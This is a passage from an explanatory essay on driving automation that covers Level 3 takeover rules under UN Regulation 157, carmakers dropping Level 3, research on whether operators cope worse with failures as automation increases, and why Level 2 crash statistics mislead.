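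Inagaki and Sheridan also argued for slowing the car as soon as it issues the request. This gives the driver more time and may itself get their attention.

They assume that the system can still stop the car, which may not be true if a failure caused the request. They also assume that drivers respond equally often to the last three designs, but people who know that the car will stop by itself may be less inclined to put down their phones. Only a large drop in responses would reverse the ranking, however, because the alternative is a moving car with nobody in control.

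They concluded that Level 3, as J3016 defined it, wasn't a reasonable target for engineers. The best of their four designs didn't meet that definition, because the system performs the fallback when the driver doesn't. It didn't match Level 4 either, because the driver is still supposed to respond. They proposed either changing the definition of Level 3 or adding a level above it. The first edition of J3016 had included such a category, called "High Automation". In his lecture, Inagaki also asked whether "modes" would have been a better word than "levels".

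The 2021 edition answers the objection only partly. A strategy for stopping the car is optional and lies outside the taxonomy. SAE International also allows a Level 3 feature to reach a minimal risk condition by itself in some circumstances, such as when the road has a clear shoulder, but doesn't require it.

Some Level 2 cars have a similar safeguard. SAE International notes that they may brake to a full stop if the driver no longer appears to be supervising. A Level 2 car can therefore protect better against an unresponsive driver than the Level 3 definition requires.

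### Ten seconds under the UN rules

Regulators have filled much of this gap. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

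Under the regulation, the system has to keep driving after it issues a request to intervene. It must make the warning stronger within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system must wait until at least ten seconds after the request before it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a stop. The driver can take over at any point during the manoeuvre.

J3016 isn't meant to set such requirements, but the contrast shows how little the label "Level 3" guarantees:

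| | J3016 | UN Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| **Driving after the request** | At least several seconds | Until the driver takes over or the car stops, with at least ten seconds before it starts to stop |
| **Stronger warning** | Not specified | Within four seconds |
| **Checking that the driver is available** | Not specified | Required |
| **No response** | The vehicle may have a strategy for stopping | The system must stop the car |

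At 130 km/h, the car travels 144 metres in four seconds and 361 metres in ten. The regulation generally limits braking during the manoeuvre to 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, the car needs another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. If it hasn't slowed down earlier, it stops 19 seconds and about 524 metres after the request. At 60 km/h, the whole sequence takes about 200 metres.

For an event known in advance, such as a freeway exit, the United Nations rules require the system to request that the driver take over early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. An unexpected event, such as a load falling from a truck, may leave much less time. The system must then request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem and deal with the hazard itself, with emergency braking if necessary.

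Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study took longer. Under the regulation, their cars would already have begun to stop, which is much better than the automation simply switching off. Stopping can still be dangerous on a fast road, because the car stops in its own lane with its hazard lights on unless it can change lanes to reach a safer place, such as the hard shoulder.

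Severe failures are also an exception. The system may then start the manoeuvre immediately, and it might no longer be able to meet all the regulation's requirements.

The rules are meant to ensure that the driver can respond to a request to take over. The system has to issue a request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. In any 30 seconds, it must also detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. When it issues a request, it has to shut off any film or game on the car's own screens.

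These checks can show that a driver is awake and free to respond, but not whether the driver knows about a truck in the next lane.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

In late 2026, no new car with an approved Level 3 feature appears to be on general sale in Europe or the United States.

Mercedes-Benz had gone furthest with Drive Pilot, which won German approval at the end of 2021 and reached Nevada and California in 2023. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that American drivers could use it only on certain freeway sections, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. In Germany, Mercedes raised the limit from 60 to 95 km/h in 2025.

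Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class in January 2026 and has also removed it from the updated EQS. At first, a spokesperson said another system would follow within two or three years. In November, technology chief Jörg Burzer said the company would concentrate on advanced Level 2 systems and then go straight to Level 4, skipping Level 3, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He expects Level 4 cars to enter mass production after 2030.

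BMW offered its Personal Pilot L3 only in Germany and only at speeds up to 60 km/h, *Где-то прогресс, а где-то регресс* in the Russian magazine Колеса.ру reports. It dropped the feature from the updated 7 Series. BMW cited the cost of developing the system and meeting regulations, according to *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* on the Polish site Interia.

China is cautiously moving the other way. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved two Level 3 models for public roads. The Arcfox Alpha S may drive itself at up to 80 km/h on designated roads in Beijing, and a Changan model at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing, according to People's Daily Online's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* and China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026). Both were still in a pilot programme in January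 2026.

Other carmakers have announced plans:

- Volkswagen is testing a Level 3 system in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.
- General Motors plans to start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*.
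- Ford also plans a system for 2028, while Stellantis has shelved its own, according to TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026).

The companies that withdrew gave cost and limited usefulness as their reasons, so their withdrawal is not evidence that Level 3 takeovers are dangerous. The systems they sold worked mostly at low speed, where a takeover is easier. At 40 mph, a car travels 179 metres in ten seconds, half as far as it would at 130 km/h. A good record at low speed would therefore be weak evidence that takeovers are safe on a fast freeway.

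### How safer automation could mean more crashes

Without good data on Level 3 takeovers, nobody can calculate their share of the risk. It is possible to show how they could cancel out an improvement in the automation. For every million miles driven with a feature:

**crashes = crashes while the automation is driving + (takeovers × risk of a crash per takeover)**

The following numbers are invented:

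| Per million miles | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes while the automation is driving | 2 | 1 |
| Takeovers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Risk of a crash per takeover | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Crashes caused by takeovers | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Total crashes** | **2.5** | **3** |

The improved automation crashes half as often while driving, but total crashes rise by 20% because each takeover is four times as risky. That could happen if drivers trusted the better system more and paid less attention to the road. Whether people actually cope worse with failures as automation does more of the work is a separate question.

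The most questionable assumption is that the number of takeovers stays the same, since a better system should need help less often. At the same risk of 1 in 5,000 per takeover, the improved system would be safer overall if it needed fewer than 7,500 takeovers per million miles. With 5,000 takeovers, the total would fall to 2 crashes. If the system still needed 10,000 takeovers, the risk of each one would have to be below about 1 in 6,700 for it to be safer overall.

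Researchers calculating this sum from real data would also have to decide when a takeover ends. If they counted only the first ten seconds, they would record a crash 30 seconds after the request as a crash in ordinary manual driving, even though Merat's drivers were still steering unsteadily at that point.

### Restarting after a stop

At Level 4, nobody has to take over in an emergency, which removes that risk, but other handovers remain. A driver may ask for control at a bad moment, for instance in a fast convoy with gaps too small for a human to manage safely. SAE International lets a Level 4 system delay the handover until the car has left the convoy.

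Handing back control is harder after the car has stopped by itself. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examined how a privately owned automated car gets going again from a minimal risk condition, the least risky state available in the circumstances. They listed nearly 30 reasons why it might have stopped, from a software error to fog or ice on the road. The stopped car isn't necessarily safe, and someone has to decide whether to leave it where it is, return it to traffic or have it taken away.

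According to Kröger and Brettin, regulations contain a good deal about how a car should stop but very little about how it should restart. An international standard from 2024 requires human involvement to restart. Under European Union rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, or a person in the car or at a remote centre, have confirmed that the cause has gone. In Germany, the car proposes manoeuvres, and the remote operator checks them and approves or selects one. In Switzerland, if the system can't move the car by itself, only a driver on the spot may move it.

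The remote operator is in a similar position to a Level 3 user. After a long period with little to do, they suddenly have to understand a scene they haven't been following. They may also be responsible for several cars and have incomplete data from each. They have more time than a driver approaching roadworks because the car has already stopped, but it may be in a live lane.

In cars approved under UN Regulation 157, the system must switch off after a minimum risk manoeuvre, and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver can't reactivate the system until they have restarted the car. Someone who slept through the request to intervene might therefore wake up on a hard shoulder and have to accelerate manually into traffic moving at 130 km/h.

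Kröger and Brettin think better automation could eventually help with restarting or even do it without a person. They consider outside help indispensable at least while such cars are being introduced, though they expect operators to make mistakes until they have more experience.

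## Do people cope worse with failures when more is automated?

A driver who takes over from a machine has seconds to work out what is going on. The operator of a chemical plant may have several minutes but faces much the same difficulty. Psychologists were writing about this problem long before cars could steer themselves, and they worried that people cope worse with a failure the more of the job the machine had been doing. If so, moving up a scale of automation would help in normal operation but make failures harder to handle.

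### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers who automated process plants often let the machine handle normal running and left people to deal with anything abnormal. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), still the usual starting point for the subject, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this gives people the hardest part of the job and takes away the routine work that had prepared them for it.

Part of her argument is that operators lose physical skills they don't use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only been watching may now control it like a beginner. When they take over, something is probably already wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual. If a reading then looks odd, they can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant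 or their own clumsy correction.

Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. At manually controlled plants, some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over from a machine immediately doesn't have that time.

People are bad at watching a machine, because they can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

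Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get less practice at intervening. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

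Bainbridge did not conclude that engineers should automate less. She wanted processes to shut down automatically where stopping them was cheap and simple. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was essential, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. For slower failures, she proposed that operators practise regularly, either by controlling the process by hand during each shift or by using a simulator.

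This argument rests on experience and other people's studies, not on an experiment that compares more automation with less. Later evidence on skill supports only part of it. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes a 2014 study in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and hand flying had held up, but their cognitive skills had declined. For example, they navigated less well without the flight management computer.

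Gawron also cites a 1990 review of accidents in automated factories, which concluded that accidents become rarer but more severe with automation. This looks like the pattern Bainbridge would expect, but the reviewers partly attributed the severity to the large amounts of energy stored in such plants, which would make an accident worse however well the operator coped.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea in 1995. People did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and the program then failed. There were five levels of help:

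1. The person did everything.
2. The program made suggestions, but the person decided and acted.
3. The program decided and acted if the person agreed.
4. The program decided and acted unless the person vetoed it.
5. The program did everything.

Gawron reports that the share of correct responses was highest with manual control and lowest with full automation. People with poorer situation awareness also took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought that control over the task explained much of the difference, since people who only watch take in information more passively. They suggested that a middle level of automation might be the best compromise.

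### Which of two systems is more automated?

A middle level of automation only makes sense if systems can be ranked. The degree of automation is an attempt to rank systems that do different jobs, using four stages that run from gathering information to carrying out an action. A system ranks higher if it does more of the work at a stage, takes on a later stage, or both.

In a hospital, the comparisons might look like this:

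| System A | System B | Which is more automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists several treatments | Recommends one treatment | B, because it does more of the same stage |
| Diagnoses the patient | Diagnoses the patient and recommends a treatment | B, because it takes on a later stage |
| Suggests possible diagnoses | Makes a diagnosis, chooses a drug and gives it through a pump | B, on both counts |
| Makes a firm diagnosis but leaves the treatment to the doctor | Leaves the diagnosis to the doctor but lists several treatments | No answer |

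In the last row, A does more of an early stage and B does a little of a later one. Ranking them would require a common unit for diagnosis and treatment, and nobody has one. The degree of automation is therefore an ordinal scale on which some pairs of systems can't be ranked. Airlines had a similar problem when they tried to rank combinations of cockpit features.

### Eighteen experiments

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey used this scale in 2014 to combine 18 experiments on tasks such as process control and aviation. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, all of which could be ranked. The researchers expected more automation to improve performance while the machine worked, but make it worse when the machine failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

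Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the researchers compared rankings instead. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by results, then measured how well the two rankings agreed with a statistic called Kendall's tau.

Suppose an experiment has four conditions: manual, low, medium and high automation. After a failure, the manual group does best, followed by medium, low and high. Four conditions make six pairs. A pair agrees if the more automated condition also did better, which is true only of low and medium. The other five pairs disagree. Without ties, tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by all pairs:

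(1 − 5) / 6 = −0.67

A tau of 1 would mean that every increase in automation improved the result, and −1 that every increase made it worse. Onnasch and her colleagues treated differences that weren't statistically significant as ties, and averaged the taus across experiments:

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau | Results as automation rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | 12 better, 3 no relation, 1 worse |
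| Manual performance after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 little or no relation, 1 better |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 no relation, 2 better |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |

Individual experiments can differ a lot from the average. In Endsley and David Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people worked on a simulated control task at various levels of automation. Situation awareness and workload both tended to rise with automation, and manual performance after failures hardly changed.

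The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the evidence for the two drawbacks is weaker. The researchers tested only for an effect in the predicted direction, which is defensible when the prediction comes first, and got *p*-values of about 0.03 for performance after a breakdown and 0.05 for situation awareness. A test that allowed for effects in either direction would roughly double both, putting them above the usual limit of 0.05.

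Tau also records only the direction of a change. A system that saves a minute on every routine task but loses one second after a breakdown could score 1 for routine tasks and −1 for breakdowns. So the averages can't show whether the losses outweigh the gains, which depends on the size of each effect and how often the automation fails.

Even so, the findings are awkward for anyone who reads a scale of automation as a safety ranking. Onnasch and her colleagues built an ordered scale and found that some results improved as systems moved up it, while others got worse.

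### From analysing to choosing

Six of the experiments compared systems that only helped people gather or analyse information with systems that also helped choose or carry out an action. In these, the trade-off looked much steeper, with an average tau of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown.

The researchers think this happens because choosing an action keeps a person's mind on the situation. People remember things better when they produce them themselves, and a similar effect may help operators who have been making the decisions carry on without the machine. The researchers advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a botched takeover would be serious. They found no support for a safe middle level of automation, because each increase seemed to add some risk.

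The −0.90 is less certain than it looks, because only two of the six experiments have a result for manual performance after a breakdown. Their taus were −0.82 and −1, and Manzey, Onnasch and their colleague Juliane Reichenbach ran both. The boundary is plausible, but two experiments from one group can't establish it.

The researchers also found no sign that the trade-off changed with the number of tasks people did at once or the quality of the displays, though they cautioned that the sample was too small to rule out an effect of displays. The participants' expertise made no visible difference either, but that finding was soon criticized.

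### The 2018 debate

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted an issue to models of how people work with automation. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue examined whether research methods were lagging behind technology. Kaber, then at North Carolina State University, wrote the opening article. He accepted that experiments on levels of automation had produced inconsistent results, but wanted to refine the levels. He thought the levels were useful and that researchers had nothing better to offer designers.

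The fiercest reply came from Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. They set out the results of those four separately:

| Participants | Routine performance | Manual performance after a breakdown | Situation awareness |
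|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel planning drone routes, outside their own specialism | −0.82 | No result | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel supervising several drones | 0 | No result | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | No result | No result |

The results in the table don't show the lumberjack pattern, and the pilots were the only group that more automation helped with routine work. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model might suit simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that there was little evidence for it in complex workplaces.

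Their table mainly shows how little anyone knew. Of the four experiments, only the one with controllers has a result for manual performance after a breakdown, so the other three couldn't have confirmed or contradicted the central prediction. Without evidence of the effect among professionals, we shouldn't assume it occurs, but we can't conclude that they are immune either.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted the whole approach. Since the early 1950s, researchers had hoped to collect enough data on human performance to predict how people would manage with any given division of work. Jamieson and Skraaning thought that, after 65 years, the concept itself was more likely to be at fault than the amount of data. They cited the airlines and a group of engineers automating oil drilling as examples of practitioners who had given up on levels. At a workshop in 2014, nobody said yes when a software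 architect from the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone there was finding levels of automation useful.

Kaber had cited the SAE levels as a success. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the levels were an abstraction negotiated between interested parties, and that leaving out emergency braking limited their usefulness for design and regulation. They thought it was not yet clear whether the levels would work any better on the roads than in aviation and drilling.

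Other contributors defended at least part of the idea. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified parts of it and elaborated others. Endsley made her position clear in her title, "Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design" (listed in an SA Technologies publication list).

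Sheridan, who helped introduce levels of automation in 1978, was more modest about what models can do for designers. He wrote in 2018 that designing large systems was still mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". On that view, levels may help an engineer think about a design, but they are not a table for looking up how people will perform.

### Nuclear operators in the simulator

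Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) re-examined their own data from four nuclear power plant simulator studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

The oldest study, from 1998, used six realistic scenarios that three experts had sorted by level of automation. The researchers later tried to check the sorting by measuring what the automatic devices did, for how long, and how often people stepped in. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification. This is a serious problem for ranking whole plants, but less so for experiments that change one feature and keep the rest the same.

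In a 2009 study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. Researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost touch with the process and identified 17 probable cases. After examining these more closely, they concluded that the expected damage to performance had not occurred. The study varied factors such as displays and staffing but not the degree of automation, so it couldn't show whether less automation would have led to better results.

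The other two studies were controlled experiments on computerised procedures, which guide operators through a task and may carry out some of the steps. In the first, at a French simulator, automation made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on situation awareness, workload or performance during failures. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they could ignore the system. Judging by the reported statistics, the sample was very small.

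The second experiment is the important one, and it appears to have been published later as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. They tested the plant's pressure relief system either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation, with eight crews in each condition. During some tests, a valve failed to close.

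| Measure | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better (*F*(3, 63) = 2.68, *p* = 0.05, effect size 0.30) |
| Dealing with the failure | No significant effect |
| Workload | No significant effect |
| Operators' own ratings of being out of the loop | Worse (*F*(3, 63) = 5.12, *p* < 0.01, effect size 0.20) |

The *F* values measure the differences between conditions relative to the variation within them. The effect size runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the otherwise unexplained variation that the degree of automation accounts for. The situation awareness result is large but only just significant. It is the opposite of the lumberjack prediction, though the operators' ratings agree with that prediction.

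### A fair test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They welcomed a study with real operators but did not accept that it tested their model.

Their main objection was that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. It varied how far the procedures were automated, but that automation worked throughout, and the failure was in the plant. A system that helps people manage faults could easily be more useful when it does more, as long as it keeps working. The lumberjack effect concerns cases where the automation itself breaks down or gives bad advice.

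They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, in which operators judged how important various readings were at a given moment. Someone can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and a well-trained operator might make such judgements well from general knowledge alone. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the measure, saying that it responded to differences between scenarios and had worked in an earlier experiment on teamwork.

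Wickens and colleagues added that the study had no measure of routine performance, so nobody could compare it with performance during failures. Eight crews might also be too few to reveal a real difference. Wickens and colleagues also thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' own ratings too quickly.

The most damaging complaint is that the procedure system never broke down, so the experiment can't show how operators would have managed when they lost it. Jamieson and Skraaning seem to have been unsure how to classify the result. In their 2018 tables they listed the lack of an effect on task performance as a result for routine work, but by 2020 they were treating it as a result for performance during a failure.

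The complaint about sample size is fair for the null results but weaker for situation awareness, where the study did detect a change. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the effect's relevance to complex workplaces was an open question.

### What counts as an automation failure?

Skraaning and Jamieson took up the main complaint in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that researchers had never properly settled what an automation failure was, and that a very narrow definition excluded relevant cases for no good reason. They described three aviation incidents that didn't fit the narrow definition, and proposed a classification:

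- **Elementary failures:** a single part of the automation breaks down.
- **Systemic failures:** equipment, logic or functions interact badly.
- **Breakdowns between people and automation:** the two fail to work together.
- **Human and organisational slips:** the cause lies further back, for example in training.

In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, one of several published comments, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) preferred to classify failures by how they come about. One of their examples is MCAS, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. It acted when the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high, the autopilot was off and the flaps were in. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor reported a high angle although the aircraft was climbing normally. As programmed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down for 8.5 seconds at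 a time for as long as the conditions held.

The program was still working when the sensor failed. The program's designers expected pilots to recognise the problem and follow a standard checklist, but did not allow for the many other alarms that the sensor fault would set off. An experiment that only switches the automation off would not reproduce most of what made these flights so difficult.

In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) doubted that the field needed an agreed classification. She worried that the phrase "automation failure" leads investigators to blame the technology rather than the organisation that didn't test it. The categories also overlap. Operators who don't understand a system may have been poorly trained, or the display may have made the system impossible to learn on the job. But she thought an imperfect list could help people test systems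 before use.

In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke wanted to look beyond one person and one machine to groups of both. The abstract of *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasizes displays that don't show the crew what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is working as designed.

The broader definition is more useful on the roads, since a Level 2 car can miss a stationary truck without any part having broken. Onnasch and her colleagues acknowledged such cases in 2014, writing that automation can fail because someone uses it in circumstances it wasn't meant for. But their figure for manual performance covers only complete breakdowns, which are easier to notice than a car's failure to detect a truck.

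But a broader definition doesn't make the faults in the 2020 experiment automation failures. A valve that sticks while the procedure system works correctly is a fault in the plant, unless the system misled the operators about it or got in their way.

### What the dispute means for a ranking

No later meta-analysis seems to have replaced the one from 2014. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combines 87 studies and reports that people with better situation awareness tend to do moderately better at their tasks. That makes it more plausible that people cope worse after a failure because they have lost situation awareness, but it doesn't show that automation causes the loss. Other researchers still treat the trade-off as established. Johnson (2025) cites it as a reason to use intermediate levels, or automation that adjusts how much it does, and slides hosted by NASA recommend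 making the system's workings more visible.

If Onnasch and her colleagues are right, a higher degree of automation is better in one respect and worse in another. Whether a step up the scale is safer or more dangerous then depends on how often the system fails and how bad the failures are.

Jamieson and Skraaning found no sign that skilled operators dealt with faults any worse when more was automated, which weakens one of the critics' arguments. But their evidence doesn't support reading the levels as a safety ranking either. They think the levels predict very little about human performance in complex work, and if they're right, the levels aren't much use for predicting safety.

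Drivers fall between the two groups of participants. They know how to drive far better than a student knows a laboratory task after a few hours. But few have practised taking over from a failed system, and none has a control room crew to help, so the student experiments may be the closer match in those respects.

The SAE levels also divide up the work differently from the degree of automation. The boundary that seemed so important in 2014, between analysing a situation and choosing an action, comes very early on the SAE scale. A collision warning at Level 0 analyses the traffic and leaves the response to the driver, while adaptive cruise control at Level 1 already decides how hard to brake. If the boundary works the same way in cars, the largest drop in how well drivers cope with failures might come between Levels 0 and 1 rather than at Level 2 or 3, but the studies of drivers' attention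 suggest otherwise, since people who still steer have to keep looking at the road. This is a good reason not to apply the 2014 results to cars level by level.

The lumberjack effect no longer applies in the same form from SAE Level 4 up. It concerns people who must take over when automation fails, and at those levels the car has to handle failures by itself.

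## Do crash records show risk falling as the level rises?

Only crash records can show how often a machine's failure leads to a collision on the road, though experiments can show how people cope with the failure. The records are good for one fleet at Level 4 and incomplete for Level 2, and there are almost none for Level 3.

### Three possible shapes

People who read the levels as a safety ranking would expect crash risk to fall with each step from 0 to 5.

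Risk might instead peak at the middle levels. In 2017 Frank Flemisch, a German researcher on human-machine systems, and his colleagues sketched a dip in safety between partial and high automation, which they called the "unsafe valley". In this range, the machine drives well enough for people to stop watching but not well enough to do without them.

Koopman illustrates the mechanism with a car that is supposed to stop at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, the driver will be ready to brake at every one. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it drives through the thousandth. Some invented numbers show how this could produce a valley:

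| How often the automation misses a stop sign | How often the driver fails to correct it | Signs run per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Always | 0.1 |

The middle system is 500 times as reliable as the worst one, yet the car runs twice as many stop signs because the driver has stopped checking. The best system hardly needs a driver. All three could be Level 2 features, since a manufacturer can require supervision however well the automation works. This dip in safety depends on the system's reliability, which the SAE levels don't measure.

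Risk may also not follow a single curve across the levels. It may depend so much on the system, the roads where it's used and how well it keeps the driver attentive that risk varies more among cars at the same level than between levels.

### Why raw crash rates mislead

Comparing crashes per mile across levels would be close to meaningless, mainly because people use different levels on different roads.

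Suppose a driver, driving manually, has one crash per million miles on freeways and four on city streets. If half the manual miles are on each, the overall manual rate is 2.5. The driver uses a Level 2 feature only on freeways, where it raises the rate from 1 to 1.2. Level 2 looks less than half as risky as manual driving, although it has made freeway driving 20% more dangerous.

Crash rates also depend on location. In figures that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, uses for comparison, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If automated cars' risk varied in the same way, a company could cut its injury crashes per mile by about 70% just by moving its fleet from San Francisco to Phoenix.

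Reporting rules also differ. People generally have to tell the police about a crash only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds about $1,000, and about half of all crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Until a rule change in 2025, companies with self-driving cars had to report even a scraped undercarriage. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 public-road crashes reported by these companies and judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police.

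Crash rates can also mislead when they use different units. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so for every million miles driven, the United States has about 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company counts each of its cars that crashes, so the right comparison is 3.3. An average fleet would look much worse than average if it were compared with 1.9.

Crash reports for Level 2 mostly show which companies know about their crashes. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes that involve these systems. By the end of 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data the cars sent automatically, while Ford's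 data programmes didn't transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of one fatal crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum. More than half of new cars from the major manufacturers can have Level 2 features, so the NTSB thinks many crashes are missing from the database.

Someone also has to decide whether to attribute a crash just after the automation switches off to the automation or the driver. NHTSA's order covers crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. This stops a company from excluding a crash because the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment. But it would still leave out some crashes that happen after more than 30 seconds, when the driver hasn't yet regained steady control.

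Finally, Koopman points out that a Level 4 test car with a safety driver and an advanced Level 2 car are hard to tell apart on the road. The same crash could therefore count as a Level 2 or a Level 4 crash, depending on which level the manufacturer declares.

### What Level 2 adds to emergency braking

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing versions of the same car with different equipment. Cars with Level 2 features usually also have automatic emergency braking, so it is otherwise easy to credit the wrong system.

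The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, did this with insurance claims, and IIHS (2024) summarises the results. Among Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019, those with collision warnings and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought any further reduction. In BMW and Mini vehicles from 2013 to 2017, warnings and emergency braking were associated with a 13% reduction, and adding adaptive cruise control increased the reduction to 25%. BMW's Level 2 system brought no statistically significant further reduction.

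The adaptive cruise control result complicates the idea that only emergency features, not convenience features, save lives. IIHS notes that drivers using adaptive cruise control tend to follow at longer distances and change lanes less.

HLDI had been more hopeful about Level 2 in an earlier bulletin, which cited "early evidence" that ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes. The insurance data couldn't confirm or rule out a benefit because they don't include the type of road. The many claims for minor bumps in town might have hidden any benefit on freeways.

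Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for that hidden benefit in police reports on the same models. At first she seemed to have found it, because on freeways and similar roads, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with emergency braking alone.

She then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use the system. If it was preventing the crashes, the difference should have shrunk there. It grew:

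| Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, compared with Rogues that had only the matching safety feature | Freeways and similar roads | Roads of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Crashes after leaving the lane | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

Something else about the cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference. Headlights may be one factor, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones. The reduction in lane-departure crashes was larger on freeways in the dark, at 43%. For BMWs, Cicchino found no significant benefit from the Level 2 system over lane departure prevention alone.

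These results count against a steady fall in risk, because the step to Level 2 brought no clear improvement. They don't show that Level 2 raises risk either, since the cars with it didn't crash more often. But a dangerous system might not show up in these results, because neither team knew when drivers had the system switched on, and most drivers use such systems only occasionally. If a driver used one for 10% of their miles and it doubled their risk during those miles, their overall crash rate would rise by only 10%, which a study of this kind could easily miss.

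The cars are also old, and newer systems may work better. The NTSB reviewed the evidence in March 2026 and still relied on the IIHS results. It concluded that Level 2 systems offer convenience but do not necessarily improve safety.

### Four fatal crashes under supervision

The NTSB's investigations are the best sources on why a driver failed to step in, which statistics can't show. They combine vehicle data with interviews, phone records and physical evidence.

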